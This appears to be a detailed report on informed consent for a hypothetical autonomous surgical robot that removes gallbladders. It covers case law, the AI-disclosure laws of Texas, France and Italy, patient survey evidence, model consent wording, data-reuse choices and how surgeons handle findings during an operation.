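Once the patient is stable, the surgeon has to establish what the robot has done. The circulating nurse can read out the log, including how many clips the robot placed and whether it cut anything. Because the robot may have misidentified the two tubes, the surgeon should identify them again from the anatomy rather than rely on the log. The surgeon should also count the clips in case one has fallen into the abdomen. If the bile ducts remain unclear, an X-ray with dye can show them before anyone cuts further.

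If the view is good, the surgeon can continue with ordinary keyhole instruments through the existing ports. Otherwise the surgeon opens the abdomen, or leaves part of the gallbladder behind to avoid cutting near the common bile duct. A keyhole clip applier and a set of open instruments should therefore be in the room before the robot starts.

The robot should not resume its part of the operation after an emergency undocking, even if it restarts normally. The team will rarely know by then why it failed, and bleeding or a misplaced clip will probably have put the patient's condition outside the robot's operating limits.

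## What patients must be told before they agree

A patient who agrees to surgery by the hypothetical gallbladder robot also accepts a small chance that the team will have to wheel it away and finish by hand. Whether the surgeon must tell the patient this depends on where the operation takes place, because some courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know and others ask what a reasonable doctor would say. Several newer laws separately require doctors to tell patients about AI, though lawmakers seem to have been thinking more of diagnostic software and chatbots than of surgical robots.

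### The reasonable patient

The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, faced a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, believing that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. This happened to Montgomery's baby, and lack of oxygen left him severely disabled.

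The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative or variant. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material cannot be decided by its percentage alone, because it also depends on the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life and the alternatives. The court added that doctors do not fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical detail or by routinely collecting signatures.

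A British surgeon should disclose the gallbladder robot's role even if it adds no risk. The duty covers risks and alternatives, and autonomy is strictly neither, since it is a way of carrying out a treatment. But the surgeon could place the same clips by hand, which is an alternative, and nobody can explain that alternative without revealing that the robot would otherwise do it. The part of the test about the particular patient also supports disclosure when, for example, a patient says "I came here because I want you to do it", because the surgeon then knows that it matters to the patient who operates.

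Doctors have to discuss only reasonable alternatives with patients. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgment. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor properly rules out six, the doctor has to discuss only the other four, plus no treatment if that is reasonable. Surgeons would still find it hard to justify not mentioning ordinary keyhole surgery, the standard way to remove a gallbladder. They could rule it out only if the robot became so much safer that operating by hand was no longer reasonable.

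The best-known US statement of the patient-based test is *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. A surgeon did not tell a 19-year-old that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and told his mother it was no more serious than any other operation. The patient became paralysed. The judges left it to a jury to decide whether a 1% risk was large enough to require disclosure, and noted that even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be significant. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people already know about, such as infection, but few people know that an autonomous robot might clip the wrong duct.

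The two courts differ on what a patient must prove afterwards. In *Canterbury*, the court asked whether a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused if properly informed. In *Montgomery*, the judges asked what Montgomery herself would probably have chosen. A patient with a sincere but unusual objection to machines would therefore have a better chance in Britain.

Neither case is much help to a patient who learns after a successful operation that a robot made the cuts. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, failing to disclose a risk has no legal consequence unless that risk occurs and harms the patient. The patient might instead sue for battery, which covers unauthorised operations. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court allowed a battery claim where another surgeon had operated in place of the one the patient had chosen. A lawyer could argue that a robot is also a substitute, but the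 argument is untested, and a broadly worded consent form might defeat it.

### The reasonable doctor

Courts in many US states still judge disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient, as most American courts did in 1972. This rule draws on doctors' knowledge of which details help patients decide, and doctors can follow it by finding out what their colleagues tell patients. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule even though it conceded that doing so would make lawsuits less predictable. It reasoned that doctors who disclose different amounts may disagree only about how much respect they owe patients, which is not a medical question.

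Under this test, it is uncertain whether surgeons must disclose a robot's autonomy, because no hospital uses a robot like the one in the gallbladder example and so no custom exists. Expert witnesses would have to rely on similar practices and published advice, and that advice favours disclosure. *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) says that surgeons must explain when the automated parts of an operation occur and what the surgeon does during them. *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) recommends that surgeons discuss the use of AI, its risks and the relationship between surgeon and robot, both in conversation and on the consent form.

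A custom of not telling patients could easily form if the first hospitals treat autonomy as one more software feature and don't mention it. Later surgeons could then cite that silence as normal practice. Surgical societies in these states should publish a disclosure standard before the first hospital starts using the robots and surgeons have habits to defend.

Both tests have exceptions for emergencies and for information that would seriously harm the patient. Neither exception gives a hospital much basis for not mentioning the robot. An emergency can justify removing an unconscious patient's gallbladder without consent, but it does not justify using the robot when the surgeon could operate by hand. A doctor may not withhold information just because the patient might then refuse, which was the obstetrician's reason in *Montgomery*.

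### Laws on telling patients about AI

Texas, France and Italy have each passed a law on informing patients about AI. All three could apply to the gallbladder robot, but none requires the surgeon to tell the patient which steps the robot performs.

| Law | Duty | Doubt about the gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since January 2026 | Disclose AI used in relation to treatment, by the day treatment begins | Whether an anaesthetised patient "interacts" with the robot |
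| France, since 2021 | Make sure the patient has been informed of a device that learned from "massive data" | Whether a few hours of recordings are "massive" |
| Italy, since October 2025 | Respect the patient's right to be informed that AI is used | How much detail the patient must receive |

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains the most detailed rule. If a provider uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment, it must give the patient a clear notice in plain language no later than the day the service or treatment is first provided, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system, which leaves it unclear whether the rule covers surgical robots. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements* describes the duty as covering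 treatment in which the patient interacts with AI, which fits a chatbot better than a robot operating on someone asleep. The law firm AGG, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, says the law could affect virtually any AI used in health care. AGG's reading fits the words "in relation to" better, and a hospital that follows it risks only giving an unnecessary notice.

Even on that reading, Texas law requires very little. A hospital could comply by giving the patient a link to a web page on the morning of the operation, when the patient is in no position to weigh alternatives. Patients cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it in court, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that the provider could have corrected to $200,000 for one that it could not. A separate Texas law requires practitioners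 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on medical records. That law might cover planning software but probably not a robot that places clips.

The French rule fits a surgical robot better because it names treatment and devices. According to the English translation in French Business Law's *Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*, a professional who decides to use a device trained on massive data must ensure that the patient has been informed and, where appropriate, warned of the resulting interpretation. A manufacturer could argue that the recordings used to train a robot like SRT-H are too few to count as massive data, but a surgeon would be unwise to rely on that argument. A version that a parliamentary committee considered, in Berta's *Amendement No 1042* (2021), required doctors to inform the patient beforehand. The translated article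 omits the word "beforehand", but ordinary French consent law already requires doctors to inform patients before treatment.

Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI technologies, according to a summary by the national federation of doctors, FNOMCeO (2025). The article containing this right also leaves decisions about care to doctors. A consent form that told Italian patients "the robot decides where to cut" could therefore describe something unlawful. A surgeon who approves every cut can truthfully tell patients that a doctor decides.

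The EU's AI Act adds no general duty to tell surgical patients that AI is being used. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people about certain systems on a list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but the list does not include surgical robots. Britain has no specific statute on this either, so *Montgomery* determines what patients there must be told.

A hospital would satisfy some of these laws by telling a patient only "we use AI", which would leave the patient knowing almost nothing about the operation. Hospitals should treat the AI laws as a minimum and tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know before agreeing, even in states that do not require it.

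### What patients say they want to know

The best evidence on what patients would find material comes from *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The interviews, held between April and July 2025, usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

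Participants rated their willingness on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two answers as high. Overall, 56% were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14% were if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. For a robot that controlled the instruments, the paper's abstract gives 46% and its main text 43%. The 46% is 23 people out of 50, but 43% cannot be a share of 50 people, so it may exclude some who did not answer. Either way, fewer than half were highly willing to let a robot control the instruments, as the gallbladder robot does.

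Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present. If the supervising surgeon will be in another building, or will watch two robots, the patient needs to be told explicitly.

The researchers also asked which facts patients would need before deciding:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used in the operation | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
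| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% |
| Whether their data will help train the robot | 76% |
| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a failure | 74% |
| The alternatives | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| What the robot cannot do | 60% |

Nearly all participants wanted to know how the robot would be used, but about a quarter did not ask for its level of autonomy. Telling patients whether the surgeon or the robot places the clips is probably more useful than giving them an autonomy level from 0 to 5. Several participants compared the robot to a trainee, and said they would also expect to be told about a trainee's part in an operation.

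The background data show, worryingly, that eight of the 50 did not know whether a robot had been used in their own past surgery. They may have forgotten, or nobody may have told them clearly, but a signed form evidently does not guarantee that patients know what happened to them.

The study has several limits as a guide to how many patients would accept a robot:

- With 50 participants, the 56% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it does not establish that most patients are willing.
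- All of them came from one hospital. The researchers contacted 572 patients by email and telephone, and people who agree to a video interview about robots may be unusually comfortable with technology. Two thirds had a college degree.
- Interviewers described the benefits of semi-autonomous surgery at the start, which may have raised willingness.
- They avoided the term "AI". In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center that did use it, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI. The questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the wording probably matters.
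- No participant was deciding about a real operation.

Asking for information is also easy, but the legal tests depend on whether a fact would matter to the decision. The fall from 56% to 14% is better evidence of that than the table is, because people changed their answers according to what the robot controls.

Other recent surveys are consistent with these findings but add little precision. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 online survey by Shen, in which people preferred semi-autonomous to fully autonomous surgery mainly because they worried about reliability and felt threatened by the machine. They also cite a 2026 survey of Chinese women by Yang and Zhao, in which the strongest influence on willingness to have robot-assisted gynaecological surgery was how easy respondents found it to understand. That survey did not concern autonomous robots, but it gives hospitals a practical reason to explain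 the surgery clearly.

### Does it matter that a machine did it?

People who think AI involvement is always material to consent base their view on the patient's right to decide who does what to their body. Patients often choose a surgeon by name and expect that person to operate, so not telling them about the AI leaves them with a false belief. Jones and Bramstedt describe a hypothetical patient whose AI-assisted robot misses a treatable cancer next to the area it is operating on. The patient learns that the robot was involved only six months later, when the cancer has grown. Both the missed cancer and the secrecy wrong the patient, and the secrecy would still be wrong if the robot had found the tumour.

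The opposing view is that patients need to be told only how the robot affects risk and benefit, as with any other equipment. Some of the Nashville patients saw the robot as "just another tool in the toolbox". Surgeons already use staplers that adjust their speed to the thickness of the tissue, and they don't ask patients to consent to the adjustment. In 2020 the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that US consent law generally does not require doctors to tell patients that AI contributed to a recommendation. Telling patients about every automated function would distract them from the risks of bleeding and bile duct injury, and a frightening description could put them off a safer option.

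This disagreement makes little practical difference for the next few years. No one knows how often a robot that clips and cuts by itself would injure patients, and a reasonable person would attach significance to that uncertainty, so even someone who cares only about risk should want the robot's role disclosed.

Even if studies eventually show that the robot and a good surgeon injure patients equally often, it seems wrong not to tell patients that a robot will do the cutting, at least while they still assume that a person does it. The risk-only view would no longer require surgeons to mention it. But both *Montgomery* and *Canterbury* base disclosure on the patient's right to decide about their own body, and patients may use that right for reasons unrelated to injury rates. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale observed that a woman may value a natural birth enough to accept extra risk for it, and a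 patient may value having a human surgeon in the same way.

A workable rule is to disclose any step in which the robot acts on the patient's tissue without a surgeon moving it, if patients would otherwise expect the surgeon to do it. For the gallbladder robot, that includes the clips and the cuts but not the automatic camera. Treating all automation as material to consent would go too far, because it would also cover software that schedules the operating room or steers the camera, and patients would soon stop reading the notice. If patients come to expect robots to place clips, not mentioning it will mislead fewer of them, but the surgeon will still have to discuss alternatives.

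### What to disclose

The barristers' magazine *Counsel* applied *Montgomery* to robots controlled by surgeons. It suggests that patients should probably be told about conventional options and their relative advantages, the surgeon's training, whether someone from the manufacturer or another qualified surgeon will be present, and what happens if the team has to switch to operating without the robot. Patients should be told the same things before surgery by an autonomous robot, along with the robot's own role and track record.

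| Question | For the gallbladder robot | An answer that is too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps does the robot perform? | It places the clips and makes the cuts; the surgeon does the rest | "The robot assists" |
| Who watches, and from where? | A named surgeon at the console in the room, who approves each cut | "Under medical supervision" |
| How often has it been done, and with what results? | The number of patients so far, here and elsewhere, and what happened to them | "Extensively tested" |
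| How can it fail? | It could clip or cut the wrong tube, let a clip slip, or stop working | "Technical problems are rare" |
| What happens then? | The surgeon takes over, perhaps after moving the robot away and making a larger cut | "We have backup procedures" |
| What are the alternatives? | The same operation by hand, or no operation for now | "You may decline" |

The explanation of who watches the robot needs particular care, because words such as "supervised" cover very different arrangements. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, define supervision as the doctor's ability to approve, interrupt, redirect or end the procedure. In their design, which has not been built, the robot navigates the womb on its own but needs a doctor's explicit approval before it cuts tissue or places an implant. Patients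 can understand such a description without technical knowledge. They should also be told which steps the doctor watches but does not approve. For example, the gallbladder surgeon approves the first clip on each tube but only watches the other two.

Patients need to know about the team's experience as much as the robot's track record. Counsel recounts the inquest into the death of Stephen Pettitt, who died in 2015 after the first robot-assisted heart operation of its kind in Britain. The lead surgeon had practised on a simulator but had received no one-to-one training. The coroner found no relevant guidelines on training for the procedure or on what to tell patients. A surgeon who is very skilled at removing gallbladders by hand may be supervising a robot for the first time, so the patient should be told how many operations the surgeon has done by hand and how many supervising a robot.

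The surgeon should also correct mistaken hopes. Some of the Nashville patients assumed that a robot would make surgery quicker and so shorten their time under anaesthetic. SRT-H was slower than an expert surgeon, and the approval pauses would make the operation longer still.

Patients may say they do not want all this detail, and the UK Supreme Court accepts that a doctor need not press it on them. The surgeon should still tell them in one sentence that a robot will do the clipping and cutting, because they cannot decide whether to hear more unless they know a robot is involved.

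### Stating a risk when there are few cases

Suppose the robot has operated on 40 patients without injuring a bile duct. If a surgeon reports "no injuries so far", many patients will hear "no risk". But 40 operations without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate as high as about 7%, far above the roughly 0.3% in ordinary keyhole surgery. Quoting 7% as the risk would be just as misleading, because the true rate could also be lower than a surgeon's.

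The clearest approach is for the surgeon to give the count, say what happened, and explain what cannot be concluded from the count. The surgeon should give the rate for the operation by hand as a comparison, and say that the robot's rate is unknown. The surgeon should still disclose the risk without a percentage, since percentages alone do not determine whether a risk is material.

A hospital should also be careful about which results it quotes. The millions of da Vinci operations are not evidence of how well a program performs when it moves the instruments itself. Results in pigs are a reason to start testing in people, but they should not appear on a consent form as success rates. If the manufacturer has retrained the program since the first 40 operations, the hospital should tell the patient how many operations the new version has done. Several of the Nashville patients did not want to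 be among the first people a robot had operated on, so the hospital should tell patients if they would be.

Chappell and Teven doubt that truly informed consent is possible for a procedure without extensive clinical experience behind it. They suggest that an ethics board might approve each case or series of cases, or that the consent form should carry a special disclosure. Their doubt seems too strong, because people who volunteer for the first trial of a drug also accept an unknown risk, and their consent is valid if they understand that it is unknown. Consent would be invalid if the surgeon sounded more certain than the evidence allows. Independent review is still a good idea, because patients cannot easily judge whether a robot is ready to be tried.

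### When nobody can explain the robot's choices

A learned policy contains no readable list of reasons for its actions. Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, argue that this undermines consent. If doctors cannot understand why a system produced its output, they cannot explain the reasons to the patient, who then cannot make an informed decision. *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, a panel description for the Hamlyn Symposium, warns that consent to surgery could likewise become a formality if neither patient nor surgeon can explain the robot's action.

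The argument for requiring explanations is strongest where a choice depends on the patient's values. Khan and Ewuoso give the example of a system that recommends a blood transfusion. A Jehovah's Witness would need to know whether it had taken religious objections into account, and there is no way to check this if the system is opaque. Placing a clip two millimetres further along the cystic duct does not depend on the patient's values. Surgeons cannot fully explain their own hand movements either, and patients consent to those based on the surgeons' training, results and supervision.

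For most of what the gallbladder robot does, patients therefore need to know what it will do, how reliably it does it and who can stop it. The surgeon can explain this without knowing why the program chose a particular movement. But some decisions during an operation involve values, such as whether to continue in a difficult abdomen or to leave part of the gallbladder behind. A robot that made those decisions without being able to explain them would create the problem Khan and Ewuoso describe. The Nashville patients seem to have made a similar distinction, since they were much more willing to let a robot control instruments than to let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. The best solution is for the surgeon to keep making such decisions and to tell the patient so.

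The surgeon should also admit what is missing, as Chappell and Teven recommend. Patients may not foresee that if the robot injures them, the log and the video may show what it did but not why. SRT-H's instructions in words would not solve this, because they give the next step but no reason for it.

### Wording for the gallbladder robot

A hospital in a hurry might write something like this:

> Your surgeon will perform your procedure with an advanced AI-assisted robotic system, which offers greater precision. Your surgeon remains in full control throughout. As with all surgery, complications can occur.

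The mention of AI might be enough for the Texas notice, but a patient could read the paragraph and still believe that the surgeon will make the cuts. "Full control throughout" is untrue of the steps that the surgeon only watches, and "greater precision" is a benefit that no one has shown in patients. The paragraph also omits the wrong-tube injury, the robot's short record, what happens if it fails, and the option of having the surgeon do everything.

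A better explanation takes about two minutes to say aloud. The robot's record in it is invented.

> I will make the openings in your skin and clear the area around two small tubes that join your gallbladder to your body. A robot will then clip and cut the tubes, and a computer program will move it, not me. I will watch on a screen in the room, and the robot must wait for me to agree before it puts the first clip on each tube and before it makes each cut. I can stop it at any time, but I might not spot a mistake soon enough. The most serious danger is that the wrong tube is clipped or cut, and you could then need a major repair operation. This happens to about 3 in every 1,000 people when surgeons operate by hand. We don't know the figure for the robot. None of the 40 people it has operated on, including 12 here with me, had this injury, but 40 is too few to tell us whether it is safer or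 less safe than a surgeon. Nobody can fully explain why it makes each movement. If the robot fails, I will finish the operation myself, and you may need a larger cut. We may have to move the robot out of the way first, which can take several minutes, and that delay matters if you are bleeding. I can do the whole operation by hand instead, and you will not have to wait longer for it. You could also leave your gallbladder in for now, and I will explain what that might mean for you. Can you tell me in your own words who will be doing the clipping and cutting?

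The closing question shows whether the patient understood the explanation, which a signature cannot do. The surgeon should ask it at a clinic visit days before the operation, while the patient still has time to think and change the plan. A written copy to take home can cover lesser matters, such as whether an engineer from the manufacturer will be present and whether the company may use the recording to train the robot.

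The promises in the explanation must also be ones the patient's hospital can keep. For example, if the hospital has no free operating slots, the surgeon should not promise that choosing surgery by hand won't mean a longer wait.

Before using the consent wording, the hospital should test it on ten people with no medical training. If more than one of them thinks the surgeon will make the cuts, the hospital should rewrite it.

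## Letting patients choose, refuse or limit what the robot decides

A patient who understands that a robot will do the clipping and cutting may still object to part of the plan. With an ordinary consent form, that patient can only sign or go without the operation.

### Separating the operation from the recordings

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Frontiers in Science, May 2026) proposes asking patients separately how far AI may take part in their procedure and whether anyone may reuse their data for research or software development. Where feasible, patients could accept AI-assisted care but refuse data reuse. They could also change or withdraw their consent to particular data uses as their care continues.

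The separate questions and the tiers solve the same problem. With a single signature, a patient who wants the robot but doesn't want its manufacturer to keep the video has to accept both or refuse both. Letting patients change their consent later helps because they first sign before anyone knows who will want the recording or why.

Some data uses cannot be optional. A hospital needs the robot's log to investigate an injury, and the AI Act will require it to keep the log. The form should tell patients this instead of offering a choice the hospital cannot honour. If a patient withdraws consent after the manufacturer has trained the control program on a video, deleting the video does not undo the training. The form should therefore give a date, perhaps 30 days after the operation, before which nobody will use the recording for training.

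A patient's choice must also be passed on with the data. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* warns that without a clear process for storing choices, nobody can guarantee that later studies will respect them. In Germany's network of university hospitals, patients who have consented at several sites must withdraw at each one separately, according to *Implementing informed consent in federated medical research*. A gallbladder patient who withdraws consent should have to tell only the hospital, and the hospital's contract should require the manufacturer to carry out the withdrawal.

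### Setting limits before the anaesthetic

Under the Frontiers in Science proposal, patients could change their consent only for data. Extending this to the operation is harder because a patient under general anaesthetic cannot withdraw consent, so the patient has to set limits beforehand and the surgeon has to apply them. A patient having robotic eye surgery under local anaesthetic could withdraw consent during the operation, and the surgeon would then finish by hand.

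The oversight requirement for the hypothetical gallbladder robot already states which choices need the surgeon's approval, such as each cut, and which the robot may make. The hospital should add a list of findings that make the robot stop and return control to the surgeon: unclear anatomy, bleeding, or anything abnormal outside the robot's task. The surgeon alone then decides whether to continue.

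These limits are the hospital's minimum. A patient may make them stricter, for example by asking the surgeon to make the cuts, but cannot waive the surgeon's approval, even if they trust machines. During the operation, the surgeon may reduce the robot's role at any time and for any reason, but nobody may expand it. The surgeon's power to reduce the role is the closest substitute for the patient's own power to withdraw consent.

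Patients should not be free to divide the steps of an operation between the robot and the surgeon however they like. Letting the robot clip and the surgeon cut, for example, adds two takeovers, each with its own risks. If simulator tests show that this combination causes more errors than either the robot or the surgeon working alone, the hospital should not offer it, because patients will reasonably assume that every option on its form is sound.

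### An unexpected finding

Jones and Bramstedt imagine a robot that comes across a cancer it was not looking for. It could cut the cancer out, ignore it or alert the surgeon. They want developers to give such robots a way to signal to the surgeon that the robot cannot determine what to do.

If the gallbladder robot encounters a tumour, the only acceptable response is to alert the surgeon, but a policy trained to clip and cut may not recognise one. The surgeon should therefore inspect the liver, gallbladder and the rest of the visible abdomen before handing over control, and keep looking while the robot works.

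Suppose the surgeon notices a pale lump on the liver as the robot moves the first clip towards the cystic duct. The surgeon stops the robot and takes over. The lump is not an immediate threat to the patient's life, so any decision about removing it can wait until the patient is awake. Courts have been strict about this. *Consent and medical treatment* describes an Indian case in which a 44-year-old woman had consented to a diagnostic and operative laparoscopy (a keyhole examination) that might become open surgery. India's top court ruled that consent to one operation does not allow surgeons to remove another organ just to benefit the patient or prevent a future danger, but only if her life or health is in imminent danger.

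Taking a small sample of the lump is a lesser step, but it can cause bleeding, so the surgeon should do it only if the patient agreed beforehand. Otherwise the surgeon photographs the lump and discusses it with the patient later.

The surgeon's other options depend on how far the operation has gone. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon can stop with nothing changed. After clipping but before cutting, the surgeon can often remove the clips. Once the surgeon cuts the duct and artery, the gallbladder has no outlet and little or no blood supply, so it has to come out. The surgeon therefore cannot follow an instruction such as "stop if you find cancer" after the first of these cuts, and should explain this when the patient gives the instruction.

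No consent form can list every possible finding. Geneticists face the same problem when they sequence a whole genome. One solution, described in *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma*, is to group unexpected results by whether treatment or prevention exists. Surgeons can group findings by how soon someone has to act.

| Finding | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | What the patient decides beforehand |
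|---|---|---|---|
| A lump on the liver | Stops | Photographs it | Whether to allow a small sample |
| A stone in the common bile duct | Stops | Removes it now or leaves it for a later procedure | Which of these to do, if both are safe |
| A third tube, or anatomy nobody can make out | Stops and does not resume | Takes an X-ray with dye, leaves part of the gallbladder behind or opens the abdomen | Whether to accept these possibilities at all |
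| Severe bleeding | Stops, or keeps holding the vessel | Whatever will save the patient's life | Any treatment the patient refuses, such as a blood transfusion |

### Refusing the robot when the surgeon is not as good

Patients may refuse the robot without giving a reason. People interviewed by Wu and colleagues wanted that option, and thought others might use it because of religious belief, ethical concerns or unease about new technology.

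Refusal is hardest to deal with when nobody at the hospital can do the operation by hand as well as the robot does. A hospital using the gallbladder robot should always have someone who can at least do the operation by hand, because the robot's supervisor must be able to clip and cut without it. If a hospital can offer patients only the robot, it has nobody to take over when the robot fails.

A milder version could become common, in which the surgeon is competent but less precise than the machine, as could happen with injections under the retina. The surgeon should then tell the patient the risks of both options, as far as anyone knows them, and a patient with capacity may choose the riskier one. A surgeon who thinks the manual operation too dangerous may decline to do it, since patients have a right to refuse treatment but not to demand it. The hospital should then refer the patient to someone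 who will operate by hand, and do so at the first appointment, before the patient has spent months on a waiting list.

Referral is only a partial answer. One of the Nashville patients had travelled four hours for surgery and hoped that robots would bring such care to smaller hospitals. If those hospitals buy robots and let their surgeons' manual skills fade, patients who refuse the robot will have to travel instead. Requiring surgeons to perform a minimum number of operations by hand, as the oversight requirement does, protects these patients' choice as well as the surgeon's ability to take over.

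### Emergencies, children and adults without capacity

*English law for the surgeon I* explains that a surgeon in England may treat an unconscious patient without consent. Relatives cannot consent for an adult unless the patient has formally given them that power, but the surgeon should ask them what the patient would have wanted. *Balancing Ethics and Innovation* (De Simone, Deeken and Catena, 2025) recommends standard protocols for telling emergency patients or their representatives about the use of AI.

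A protocol should also cover whether to use the robot. When nobody can ask the patient, the surgeon should operate by hand unless good evidence shows that the robot would be safer for that patient. The gallbladder robot will rarely be an option in an emergency, because emergency gallbladders are usually inflamed and so outside its operating limits. The rule will matter more for robots designed for emergencies, such as one that stops bleeding from inside a blood vessel. After the operation, the surgeon should tell the patient what the robot did, and nobody should reuse the recording until the patient has agreed.

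Some emergency patients are able to consent. *Broad consent in the emergency department* (Fischer-Rosinský, Eienbröker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to obtain patients' consent to data reuse in four German emergency departments. Of 1,138 patients, 553 were able to consent. Among the 353 whom staff judged unable, the most common reason was a language barrier (35.4%), which an interpreter or a translated form could often have overcome.

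For a child, parents usually decide, but the surgeon should also ask the child. The German hospitals' network now has separate consent documents for ages 7–11 and 12–17, and surgical teams could do the same. Before discussing consent, the team should check the robot's operating limits, because a robot trained on adult anatomy should not be used on a small child. If parents agree to reuse of the recording, the hospital should ask again when the patient becomes an adult.

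An adult with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of a robot but still be clear about not wanting a machine to operate. As long as there is no evidence that the robot is safer, the surgeon can follow that wish without any downside. If evidence emerges that it is safer, whoever decides for the patient should weigh the wish against the benefit, and give more weight to a wish the patient expressed before losing capacity.

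### When the plan changes after the patient signs

Suppose a patient signs the consent form in March, when the robot has operated on 40 people. In April the manufacturer retrains the control program, and by the patient's operation in May the new version has operated on three people. Even if a regulator approved the change in advance, the patient consented after hearing only about the old version's record.

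One simple way to decide whether a software update requires a new consent conversation is to reread the explanation the patient was given. If the update makes any part of it untrue, such as the description of what the robot does, how often it has done so or how it can fail, the patient needs a new conversation. If the update only corrects the spelling on a menu, a note in the record is enough. The consent form should state the software version so that someone can make this comparison.

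The new conversation should not wait until the patient is outside the operating room. MDDUS's *Consent* quotes an English judge, Mr Justice Green, who said in the Thefaut case that the risks of planned surgery should not be explained for the first time just before it begins, because by then the surgeon is short of time and the patient is "psychologically committed to going ahead". A hospital that discovers an update on the morning of surgery should use the old version if that is still permitted, operate by hand with the patient's agreement, or postpone. It could avoid this problem by installing updates only after treating everyone who has consented to surgery with the previous version.

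None of this would work for a robot that learns continuously. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that future robots will refine their movements from operation to operation. Each patient would then be treated by a slightly different version of the program, and the surgeon could not quote a track record for any version. Hospitals should insist on fixed versions until there is a better solution.

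Converting from the robot to the surgeon's hands, or to open surgery, needs no new consent if the patient agreed to the possibility beforehand. A patient cannot accept the robot and rule out open surgery in all circumstances, because opening the abdomen may be the only way to stop a bleed. The surgeon should resolve any disagreement about this in the clinic or decline to operate. But if the patient chose the surgeon over the robot, the surgeon must not switch to the robot during the operation, even if the case is tiring.

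### Evidence from biobanks and hospital records

Researchers have tested tiered and continuing consent mostly on people donating data or samples, not on patients choosing how a surgeon will operate. People probably agree to share a blood sample more readily than they agree to let a robot operate on them, so the acceptance rates do not transfer to surgery. The studies' findings about forms, memory and staff time are more useful.

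How many patients take part depends heavily on how staff ask them. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (Richter, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-item consent form that staff explained in person at a German rheumatology clinic. Of 390 patients, 292 (75%) signed it. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports on an Australian heart study that invited participants to set their choices on a website. Of those first invited around the time they joined the study, only 15.5% registered, as did 11.8% of those the researchers emailed later.

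Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, report that when a Dutch hospital asked all new patients whether their data could be reused, 65% of the 101,437 patients agreed, 8% refused and 27% gave no answer. Most of the non-responders whom staff telephoned had missed the question or thought they had already agreed. Under the hospital's previous system, which assumed consent unless patients objected, about nine in ten patients had not known that researchers might use their data.

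In the Dutch figures, patients born in Turkey or Morocco refused more often (20% and 25%, against 8% of those born in the Netherlands), and 40% of patients aged 80 or over did not answer. If a robot were retrained only on recordings from people who agreed, its training data would include fewer patients from these groups. The manufacturer should check for these gaps and recruit patients to fill them, which is better than taking away the choice.

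**People choose selectively when the options differ in ways they care about.** In the Australian study, 82% let universities use their data but only 45% let companies use it, whereas at the German clinic, 78% of those who signed agreed to all eight items. The options offered also affect what people choose. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* describes a randomised trial in which 84% of 323 participants agreed to public release of their genetic data. After researchers explained all the options, including restricted release, 53% still chose public release. A hospital that offers only "robot" or "no operation" should therefore not take a high acceptance rate as evidence that patients want the robot.

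**Few people change their minds later.** *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports on 13,393 people in northern Italy who could revise their choices at any time. Between 2011 and 2018, 22 of them changed a choice. None of the 91 Australians who registered did so, even though the researchers notified 50 of them that someone had used their data. People may have been content with their choices or forgotten that they could change them. Half of the Italians' changes came within about 18 days. The group is very small, but this timing suggests that a telephone call between the clinic visit and the operation would help surgical patients more than an expensive app.

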